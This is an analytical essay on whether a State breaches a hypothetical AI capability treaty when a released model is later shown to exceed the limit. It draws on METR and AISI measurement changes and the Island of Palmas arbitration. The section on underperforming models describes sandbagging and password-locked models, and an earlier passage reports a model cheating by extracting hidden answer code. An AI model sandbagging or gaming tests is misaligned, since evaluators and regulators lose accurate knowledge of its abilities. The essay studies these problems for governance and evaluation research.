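# Was there a breach at release? Intertemporal law and AI models later found to exceed a treaty limit

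## The question, the dates and three ways to write the limit

A capability threshold is a level of ability above which a rule bars a developer from releasing an AI model or imposes extra duties on the developer. The ability might be finding flaws in software or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. AI companies already apply such thresholds to themselves, and researchers and campaigners want governments to write them into international agreements.

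Tests before release show what the testers managed to get out of a model, and a better technique may later get more out of the same model. Suppose a treaty of that kind is in force, a developer releases a model that passed its tests, and nine months later someone shows that the model exceeds the limit. The State that allowed the release may have broken the treaty on the day of release, begun to break it later, or never broken it. The answer depends on how the treaty words its limit and on intertemporal law, the part of international law that settles which moment's rules apply to a fact.

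### Models, release and elicitation

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are fixed during training. Releasing a model means letting people outside the developer use it. Users reach a hosted model through the developer's servers, so the developer can withdraw access. Anyone can download and keep the parameters of an open-weight model, and no later order can recall those copies.

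Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for their own models in 2023, and 16 developers signed safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), companies have since published frameworks in which crossing a threshold triggers measures such as a pause in deployment, though most of the definitions are qualitative. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the assessments behind these frameworks as checking whether a model has any of a list of prespecified capabilities. The "red lines" for AI under international debate would go further by requiring developers to demonstrate, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a given dangerous capability, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

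Tests are poor at showing that a model lacks an ability, because results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget or further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The same weights may fail at a programming task until someone gives them a way to run code and read the error messages. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a completed task proves an ability and so sets a lower bound on what the model can do. A failed task proves much less, since the fault may lie in the method. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that an outsider with better software around the model, or more computing power, can beat a developer's own results, and that some models strategically underperform when tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method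 as a claim about one testing configuration.

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, responds to this by testing for what a model could do with a plausible amount of improvement after training. Its example protocol also adds a safety margin meant to cover later gains. The worry is practical, because the score of one released model, OpenAI's GPT-5, changed when testers measured it a second time.

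### No such treaty is in force

No treaty in force limits what an AI model may be able to do. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it aims to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). It has not taken effect because it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.

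Talks elsewhere are at an earlier stage. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a decision to keep talking and no firm commitment. Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for it, none of which caps AI capability.

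Existing drafts differ over models already on the market, and most avoid capability scores altogether. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most set their limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at values between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. That number is largely settled once training ends, so later discoveries seldom change it. But compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, which is why capability limits still appeal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest existing agreement. Arms control is only a partial model, though, because inspectors can't count a model's abilities the way they count missile launchers. Any answer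 about a capability treaty therefore has to come from general international law and from disputes about other subjects.

### Model M

An invented case makes the question specific. In it, an agreement governs Model M, which a private company produced.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | The agreement enters into force. It bars the release of models that succeed on more than 50% of an agreed set of tasks. |
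| 1 June 2028 | The company releases M, whose best score so far is 38%. |
| 1 March 2029 | Researchers with a new method get 61% from the same weights. |
| 2030 | A tribunal rules on whether the company's home State broke the agreement. |

Two variants each change one fact. In the early-release variant, the company releases M in 2027, before the agreement binds anyone. In the lowered-limit variant, the parties cut the limit from 50% to 35% in January 2029. M's old score of 38% then exceeds the limit two months before the new method appears.

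If M is hosted, in March 2029 the State can still order the company to take it offline. If M is open-weight, the State no longer has that option, and it had to take most useful measures before 1 June 2028. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* divides a developer's duties in the same way, with continued monitoring for hosted models and elicitation testing before release for open-weight ones.

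The example deliberately leaves out one real difficulty, which is that people disagree about what a test score shows. Scholefield and colleagues note that a model that answers questions about biology cannot necessarily help a non-expert build a weapon. In the example, the legal limit is itself a test score, so the tribunal does not have to decide how dangerous M is.

After a release, the law, the method of measurement, or the model and its tools may change. The law changes in the lowered-limit variant. The method changes in March 2029, when the weights and tasks are the same and only the way of using M is new. The company may train a hosted M further or connect it to a new database, and people who downloaded an open-weight M may do the same in private. A score of 61% from retrained weights would be weak evidence about what the company released in June 2028.

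Testers' elicitation methods include some further training, so the line between a new method and a new model is unclear. METR counts fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, among the things to allow for when outsiders might obtain the weights. A treaty would have to specify how much retraining still brings out M's own ability and how much creates a new model. That question does not arise on M's dates, because the 61% result came from the released weights.

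### Three limits

Let s(m, e) be the percentage of the agreed tasks on which model m succeeds under elicitation method e. Call the method of March 2029 e₁, so s(M, e₁) = 61. The company had tried several methods before release, and none gave more than 38. The phrase "more than 50% of an agreed set of tasks" does not specify an elicitation method, and a drafter could fill that gap in at least three ways.

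| Limit | A model m exceeds it if | M on 1 June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-test limit | s(m, e₀) > 50, where e₀ is one method that the treaty names in advance | Within the limit |
| Reasonable-effort limit | s(m, e) > 50 for some e that competent testers could reasonably use | Depends on whether e₁ was within their reach |
| Latent-capability limit | s(m, e) > 50 for some possible e, known or unknown | Over the limit |

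If the company ran the named test e₀ among its others, M scored at most 38 on it. M is then still within the fixed-test limit in 2030, because the 61% came from a different method. With a fixed test, everyone knows on the day of release whether the model complies. The drawback is that from March 2029 the treaty permits a model with exactly the ability the parties meant to keep off the market. Developers also have an incentive to prepare for a fixed test.

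Under the latent-capability limit, M exceeded the threshold from the start, because nothing in s(m, e) refers to a date. The same weights, given the same tasks by the same method, would have scored 61% in June 2028, give or take some random variation, so the researchers in March 2029 discovered a capability M already had. No developer can ever show compliance with this limit, since every test result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Read literally, the limit may also cover almost any model, because e could include unlimited retraining, or a tool that does the tasks by itself, which would raise the score above 50%. A workable version needs to restrict what counts as a method.

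The reasonable-effort limit is the hardest to apply. Let R(t) be the set of methods that competent testers could reasonably use at time t. If e₁ combined published techniques at ordinary cost, it was in R(June 2028) and the company's testers missed it. If it relied on an idea that nobody had before 2029, or needed a thousand times the usual computing budget, it was not in R(June 2028). By 2030 the method is public and probably belongs to R either way. The tribunal therefore has to decide a question of fact, which is what testers could reasonably have done in June 2028, and a question of law, which is whether R(June 2028) or R(2030) applies. The question of law decides the case if e₁ was outside R at release but inside it by the time of the ruling.

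"Reasonable" also has to be judged against some standard, which could be the usual practice of AI companies or the effort a determined misuser would make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the second standard. It gave one company's framework half marks on this point because the framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but gave no empirical evidence that these matched what likely attackers would try. A safety margin of the kind METR recommends would have helped in M's case only if it was large, since M was 12 points under the limit at release and the new method added 23.

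### When a State is responsible

Whether M exceeded the limit and whether a State broke the agreement are separate questions. The standard starting point for the second is the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them. Under Article 2, a State commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, which may be a failure to act, breaches one of its international obligations. Article 13 adds that the obligation must bind the State when the act occurs, which is the State's obvious defence in the early-release variant.

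Damage is not a general requirement. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that whether a claimant has to show damage depends on the obligation. If an agreement bars release as such, a State could be in breach over M even if nobody had misused it by 2030.

Attribution is the larger obstacle, because M's developer is a private company. The International Law Commission considers that a State is responsible for the conduct of its organs and of those who act under its direction, instigation or control, but that the conduct of private persons is not as such attributable to it. The Commission illustrates this with the Tellini case of 1923, in which assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission sent to mark the border between Greece and Albania. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a State is responsible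 for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminal to justice.

Some exceptions could apply to AI. A release by a government laboratory would be the State's own act. So would a release that the company made on the State's instructions, or one that the State later adopted as its own. If a ministry licenses each release, the licence is an act of the State even though the release is not. Under Article 5, a licence from a private testing body is also an act of the State if the law empowers that body to grant licences.

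Without a link of this kind, the State is responsible in connection with M's release only if it breached a duty to control developers or to prevent certain releases. The breach is then the State's own act or omission. The International Court of Justice took this approach to private polluters in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, holding that a State may be responsible if it fails to limit private emissions by regulation because it did not exercise due diligence. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) reproduces the passage.

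Such a duty may be an obligation of result or an obligation of due diligence. An obligation of result requires the State to bring about or avoid an outcome, however much care it takes. A due diligence obligation requires the care that the risk and the available knowledge call for. The International Court of Justice has described the duty to prevent environmental harm as "one of conduct and not one of result". The State must use all means reasonably available to it, but it is not responsible merely because harm occurs.

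The wording would determine whether M's release was a breach. If each party guaranteed that no developer under its jurisdiction would release a model above the limit, then under a latent-capability limit M's home State broke that guarantee on 1 June 2028, although no one knew it at the time. Ignorance would be a weak defence. Force majeure, the closest defence in the Commission's articles, covers events that make performance materially impossible, and the State could have performed by keeping M off the market. Under a fixed-test limit, the State would not have broken the same guarantee.

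Suppose instead that each party must take all reasonably available measures to prevent such releases. Even under a latent-capability limit, the State can then answer a claim of breach if it required serious testing and acted on the results, but not if it required no tests or ignored a warning that a method like e₁ was close. Carelessness alone may not be enough for a breach, though, because under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a duty to prevent an event is breached when the event occurs. If a State never tested anything but its developers happened to release only models under the limit, there would have been no prohibited release for it to prevent.

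## GPT-5 measured twice: how a released model's score can change

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR published a score for it the same month. In January 2026 METR published a second score that was 55% higher. A tribunal judging Model M would also have two scores for one model, and would need to know why they differ before concluding anything about the day of release.

### METR's time horizon

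METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for two hours. Models typically finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

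METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. Its staff then connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it, and they adjust the set-up on a few practice tasks. The model makes six attempts at each test task, within a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers check for cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results:

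p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert needs for a task, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

GPT-5's results were very uneven, which the single number doesn't show. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a time horizon is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

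### The re-estimate of January 2026

METR re-estimated 14 models in January 2026. Four of them show the pattern, with horizons in minutes and confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
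| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |

METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR has human timings for only five of them and estimates the rest. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to a widely used framework called Inspect.

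METR attributes most of the change in scores to the new task suite and random noise between runs, and a small share to the software. To check the software, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. Two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria, the old system. On the new tasks, the three models it compared scored almost the same under both (o3 got 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect). GPT-5 was in neither comparison, so it's unclear how much of its 76-minute increase came from the tasks, noise or software.

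Better elicitation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since it would not have lowered GPT-4's score. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes what it is estimating. The two GPT-5 scores therefore measure slightly different quantities, even though both are in minutes.

GPT-4's fall may also look worse than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 models on the same 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI. Both of GPT-4's scores fall in that range, where a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in horizon.

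### A limit of 180 minutes

If a treaty had barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 180 minutes, GPT-5 would have been under the limit on the first measurement and over it on the second. Both intervals, however, include 180 minutes.

A rough calculation shows that neither score settles whether GPT-5 was above 180 minutes. If the ranges are 95% intervals and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it was above 180 minutes is about 23% on the first score and about 70% on the second. These figures are only a guide, because a confidence interval does not strictly give a probability of this kind. A tribunal that asked whether a breach was more likely than not might find one on the second score. A tribunal that required convincing evidence would not, nor would it accept either score as proof that GPT-5 complied. The outcome could therefore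 depend on which side has the burden of proof, as it could in disputes over weapons limits, where measurement error is an old problem.

The intervals matter less if the treaty names the tasks. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, so they mostly reflect how much a result might change with other similar tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. With a fixed list of tasks, as in Model M's limit, only the variation between runs remains. If the agreed set had 100 tasks and M tried each once, random variation would have a standard deviation of at most about 5 percentage points on either score, so chance would be unlikely to explain a rise from 38% to 61%.

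If the treaty had named the original 170-task suite, GPT-5's score would still be 138 and the January result would be irrelevant. But if the treaty had referred to METR's latest estimate, GPT-5 would have exceeded the limit because METR edited a list of tasks. It's hard to see why a State should be responsible for that, unless it had agreed in advance to accept such updates.

Changing the scoring formula can also change a result. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A 20% cut would take a score of 214 minutes to 171, back under the invented limit, without a new test. The formula can also lower a model's score when its record improves. When METR's analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon dropped from 12 hours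 to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

Other choices have effects of a similar size. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A drafter who wanted to use time horizons would have to specify how to handle all of this in the text. Using a plain percentage of tasks, as in M's case, avoids the problems with the curve but not the problem of cheating.

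By late 2026, newer models had surpassed GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the suite it had adopted in January. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A treaty limit tied to a fixed test suite could therefore stop distinguishing between the best models within months, and replacing the suite would again produce scores that can't be compared with earlier ones.

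### More tokens for the same model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has documented cases in which the same model scored higher on the same tasks only because testers let it work for longer.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests on models released in or before November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a security company, each used some of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Typical tests allow a tenth as much or less. Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew, more so for the newer models. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

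OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI keeps the cap in its standard tests to compare models over time, and acknowledges that the capped results understate what the models can do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other subjects:

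| Tasks | Change in token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance up about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance up about 22% |
| Hacking tasks, best current models | 2.5 million to 50 million | 80% time horizon up from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Simulated attack on a company network (about 20 hours for an expert) | At least 30 million | No model finished with less |
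| Health questions | Various | No gain beyond the usual budget |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, so these hours are not comparable with METR's 50% figures. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running its code. That would explain the flat result on health questions. AISI also cautions that the gains may not hold for all software tasks.

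For hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, Model M would go from 38% to 50% with about 4.7 times the company's original budget, and to 61% with about 19 times. A rise as large as M's could therefore come from a larger token budget alone.

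AISI's longer attempts, at 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Under a reasonable-effort limit, a State could hardly argue that such a test was too expensive for competent testers to run.

It is harder to say when testers may stop, since each further doubling of the budget adds only the same few points. AISI checks whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. If it is, the score is only a lower bound. AISI is also trying to work out the smallest budget at which the curve flattens. A tribunal could ask the company for its curve from June 2028. If M's score had levelled off at 38%, the company had a decent reason to stop. If it was still rising, the company had been warned that a larger budget could produce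 a higher score.

The price of tokens is also falling. A run that was unreasonably expensive in June 2028 might be routine by 2030. It would then belong to the set of reasonable methods, R(t), without any new discovery.

### Four causes of a higher score

A model can score higher the second time because the test changed, the testers put more effort into known methods, they used a new method, or the model itself changed. The cause affects what the higher score proves about the model on the day of release.

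| Cause | Were the weights the same? | Does the new score show the ability was there at release? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed test | Yes | It shows an ability on the new test, which may not be the one the treaty limits |
| More effort with known methods | Yes | Yes |
| New method | Yes | Yes, unless the method itself supplied the ability |
| Changed model | No | No |

The difference between more effort and a new method matters mainly under a reasonable-effort limit, because M was over the latent-capability limit at release either way.

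In practice it can be hard to tell one cause from another. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed between the best and worst scaffolds by 28 percentage points if attempts affected by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points if they count as failures. Switching scaffolds might therefore account for all of M's 23-point rise. All three scaffolds followed familiar designs, so this looks like effort with known methods, but one had different web tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap.

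Tools are generally a borderline case. Testing M with an ordinary code editor that everyone had in June 2028 shows what M could do then. If M is instead given a tool that appeared in 2029 and does the difficult part of the task itself, the higher score is mostly evidence about the tool. A treaty could deal with this by listing the tools that testers may use, but the tests would then miss what outsiders will do with better ones.

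Further training raises a similar doubt, though the amount of it is some guide, because a handful of examples can't teach much.

A model can also change while keeping its name. After AISI first reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). The newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three out of ten attempts. Someone who knew only the product name might have thought this was a finding about the earlier version. For a hosted M, the tribunal would need proof that the weights in March 2029 were the same as in June 2028.

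The clearest evidence would come from running the old and new methods on the original weights with the same tasks. METR did something like this when it compared its two software systems. But it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, while the rest needed large changes to the scaffold or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR could test two models, an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview, on the new tasks only because it did so before OpenAI withdrew them.

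So if the State orders the company to take a hosted M offline in March 2029, as the treaty probably requires, the order may also cut off the best evidence of what M could do at release. Somebody would have to keep the old weights, much as Olympic laboratories keep old samples. An open-weight M is easier to retest, because anyone with a copy can do it.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A new method may also succeed because the model was sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. If M scored 38% in June 2028 because it was sandbagging, it had the ability at release and the company's testers missed it.

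Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers have built to sandbag. A common type is the password-locked model, trained to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers know how well the model does with the password, so they can tell how much of the hidden ability a technique recovers.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested eleven such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their technique leaves the weights unchanged and resets part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. It needed only two to five pairs of examples and recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. A correction based on school science questions also restored answers on a separate test of hazardous knowledge. School science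 can't have taught the models that material, so this is good evidence that they already had the knowledge.

They also tried it on three password-locked models made public by other researchers, who had reported in 2025 that techniques of this general kind failed. The new version recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two of the models and 44% on the third. This resembles M's case, because a later technique got more out of unchanged weights. It differs because ordinary further training had already worked on password-locked models, so competent testers in 2025 could have used that instead.

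Recovery was fragile on a general reasoning model that the researchers had locked for programming tasks. It failed on a model whose makers had trained both its answers and its internal activity to change when the password was missing.

There is reason to doubt that these successes would carry over to a model like M. In their main tests, on password-locked models, Le and colleagues used the model's behaviour with the password as their example of honest behaviour, but a real tester has no password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knew the password would not need elicitation, and starts instead from a partial recovery that doesn't require the password. Le and colleagues partly address this problem by testing a model that had learned to underperform whenever it saw signs of a test,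 and they recovered about 99% of the gap. But that model was small, and they had trained it to sandbag and knew which signs triggered it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that hidden capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of goals they developed in training. Its experiments used ten models and one team of testers, too few to estimate how often such tests would catch a sandbagging model. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that a technique's success on a purpose-built model does not show that the technique is strong if the model is trivial to unlock.

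METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged GPT-5 unlikely to be strategically underperforming (sandbagging), partly because of an automated review of its written reasoning. Sandbagging is therefore an unlikely explanation for its 76 extra minutes. There might be no such review for M, and failed attempts to raise its score would not show whether it was sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that a low score can also mean the model has lost the ability, so that testers have nothing to recover. Researchers can check this in a model built to reveal its ability when given a password, but nobody has a password for M.

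## Island of Palmas: judging an act by the law of its time

Even if the March 2029 result proves that Model M could pass the 50% mark on the day of its release, M's home State could object that a tribunal in 2030 would be holding a 2028 release to a 2029 standard. International law has a rule against judging past acts by later law. Lawyers usually trace it to the Island of Palmas arbitration, which concerned a small island lying between the Philippines and what were then the Dutch East Indies.

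### The dispute over the island

Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in December 1898 by the Treaty of Paris. The treaty drew lines around the archipelago, and the island of Palmas, which the Dutch called Miangas, lay inside them. In January 1906 the American general Leonard Wood landed there and was surprised to see a Dutch flag on the beach. The two governments exchanged letters for years and in 1925 agreed to let a single arbitrator decide. Max Huber, a Swiss lawyer, gave his award in *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 1928).

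The United States claimed the island through Spain. Since Spain could transfer only what it had, Huber had to decide whether Palmas was Spanish in 1898. The main American argument was discovery. A Spanish expedition probably saw the island in October 1526, but there is no record of a landing. When Spain searched its archives for the Americans, it found no precise evidence that it had ever governed the island. The United States also relied on a peace treaty of 1648 and on the island's closeness to the Philippines. Huber rejected both arguments. The treaty confirmed what each side actually possessed, and nobody had shown that Spain possessed Palmas. No rule gave a State an island outside its territorial waters just because its other territory was near.

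The Dutch claim rested on the acts of Dutch officials and their local vassals. From 1677 the Dutch East India Company made contracts with vassal rulers on the nearby Sangi islands, and Palmas belonged to one of their small states. The early evidence was thin, but included a regulation on criminal justice in 1701 and a decision in 1726 about which ruler's subjects some islanders were. By the late nineteenth century there was more, including a tax of one florin a head, a Dutch coat of arms delivered in 1896 and two visits by a Dutch warship in 1898. Huber found that this continuous and peaceful display of authority gave the Netherlands sovereignty.

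### The two branches

Both governments accepted that a legal fact "must be appreciated in the light of the law contemporary with it", not the law in force when a dispute about it arises or is settled. On its own, this first branch of the intertemporal rule helped the Americans, because Huber was willing to assume, with every reservation, that in the early sixteenth century a State became sovereign over land merely by seeing it.

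He then separated the creation of a right from its existence. The law of 1526 settled whether Spain had acquired a right in 1526. But under the second branch, he wrote, the continued existence of that right "shall follow the conditions required by the evolution of law". By the nineteenth century, international law required a State to occupy territory effectively, which meant actually exercising authority there. Spain had not done so on Palmas, so discovery alone could not support its claim in 1898.

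Huber also considered the view that discovery gave Spain only a provisional title, which Spain had to complete by occupying the island within a reasonable time. Spain never occupied it, and he held that a provisional title could not defeat the Dutch display of authority.

The second branch was probably not necessary to the result. Huber held separately that a continuous and peaceful display of authority could prevail even over another State's earlier, complete title. He added that the Netherlands would have won on the relative strength of the two claims even if its evidence of continuous display had fallen short. The parties had agreed on the first branch, so he didn't have to defend it. The award owes its influence more to the many lawyers who later adopted Huber's wording than to what he had to decide.

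### Objections to the second branch

Early critics thought the second branch made old rights insecure, because if keeping a title depends on the law as it develops, a State that acquired land lawfully may lose it when the rules change. Li (2018), in *International Intertemporal Law*, traces this objection to Philip Jessup in 1928 and Willem Versfelt in 1933. Louis Goldie and Robert Jennings answered it in 1963 by defending the separate treatment of acquisition and maintenance, and Li observes that later international decisions seem to have followed Huber on both points.

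Lawyers have also disagreed about what the second branch means, and Wheatley (2020), in *Revisiting the Doctrine of Intertemporal Law*, sets out four readings. Hersch Lauterpacht thought Huber had departed from the accepted view. Rosalyn Higgins thinks he never meant the branch to apply outside disputes over territory. Jessup took it to mean that a new rule destroys rights acquired under the old one. Huber himself presented it as a way to choose between successive legal systems. Wheatley complains that Huber never explained how Spain lost its title or why the Dutch claim was better. That is a little harsh, because Huber did hold that a display of authority can defeat an earlier title, though he left unclear how that holding fits with the second branch.

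The Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, tried to clarify the subject in a 1975 resolution, *The Intertemporal Problem in Public International Law*. It starts from the first branch and sorts rules by what they regulate. A rule about a single fact applies only to facts that occur while the rule is in force. A rule about an existing situation applies to any situation that exists while the rule is in force, even one that began earlier. The resolution treats the continuing effects of a legal act, such as a grant or a licence, like existing situations.

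Ulf Linderfalk, whom Wheatley quotes, thinks the resolution contains practically nothing on whether the second branch is valid or what it means. The resolution never mentions the branch, but its provisions on situations and continuing effects achieve much of the same result, since they apply a new rule to old arrangements from the date of that rule.

*The Application of International Legal Norms Over Time* (Linderfalk, 2011) argues that the second branch is no exception to the first, because both apply the law in force at the date of whatever the tribunal is judging. Spain's sighting of Palmas was an event, judged by the law of 1526, and its supposed sovereignty in 1898 was a state of affairs, judged by the law of 1898, so neither law applies retroactively. This seems right, and it fits the award, where Huber derived both branches from "the same principle". It does not answer Jessup's practical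 worry, because a right that lapses only prospectively is still lost. Linderfalk also argues, against Higgins, that the second branch applies to more than territory.

Wheatley sees a further tension when the law was changing at the time of the act. In November 1965 the United Kingdom separated the Chagos Archipelago from its colony of Mauritius, which became independent in 1968 without those islands. The British government later argued that peoples had no legal right to self-determination until after the 1960s. But in a 2019 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that the right had become part of customary law, which is formed by what States generally do and accept as binding, by December 1960. To confirm this, the Court relied on a 1970 United Nations declaration, which did not yet exist when the British government was taking advice in 1965.

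Wheatley defends the Court. While the law is in transition, nobody can be sure that a new rule will become established, so a court has to apply the old one. Once everyone agrees that the law has changed, a court can look back and identify when it did. Wheatley believes the same Court would have found the separation lawful in the late 1960s, and that it was still correct to find it unlawful in 2019. On this account, the second branch means both that new rules can set conditions for keeping a right and that conclusions about the law on a given day can change with the date on which someone examines the evidence.

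*A Few Comments on "Revisiting the Doctrine of Intertemporal Law"* (Opinio Juris, 2021) accepts that a court in 2019 could reach a different answer but objects to the idea that the court would be discovering the one true law of 1965. The law of the 1960s allowed several defensible answers, and Higgins had already argued for a right to self-determination in 1963. On this view, Britain's mistake was to treat the majority opinion of the time as the only possible one. Wheatley conceded in a published comment that the original article is biased towards single correct answers.

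M's case mostly avoids this dispute. The limit is in a written agreement that entered into force on 1 January 2028, so nobody has to work out when a custom formed. The dispute could still arise over a vague word such as "reasonable", which may have had several defensible meanings in June 2028.

### New law and new evidence

Huber's rule determines which law applies to a fact but does not restrict the evidence that may prove it. If the 50% limit bound the State on 1 June 2028 and M had the ability on that day, a tribunal that relies on the 2029 method to prove this still applies the law of June 2028 to a fact of June 2028.

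The Permanent Court of Arbitration's award contains several examples of later evidence about earlier facts. Huber had to establish that the island named in Dutch contracts of 1885 and 1899 was Palmas. A Dutch map of 1886 showed the island too far south and east, but when Huber compared it with modern charts, he found no other island that it could be. Linguists also explained how one local name could produce the more than a dozen spellings in the Dutch records. This evidence helped Huber identify the island the contracts referred to without changing the law that governed them.

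In statements made after 1924, islanders and officials described tribute and appointments going back decades. Huber gave these statements some weight because documents partly supported them. He also considered events between 1899 and 1906, which could not establish who owned the island in 1898 but could help show what the situation was just before then.

In 1919, islanders told American investigators about regular visits by Spanish ships and a Spanish tax. Huber gave these accounts no weight because an exhaustive search of the surviving records found nothing to support them and because they dated from after the dispute began. He also excluded events after 1906, citing the general principles of arbitral procedure and an understanding between the two governments.

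Such a cut-off is sensible because, once States are in dispute, either can send officials to raise a flag and then cite the flag as proof. Testing M's weights in 2029, by contrast, does not change what they were in 2028. The tribunal would still want to know who ran the test, whether the weights were the original ones and whether someone else could repeat the result. Those questions affect how far it should rely on the 61% figure, but they do not justify ignoring it.

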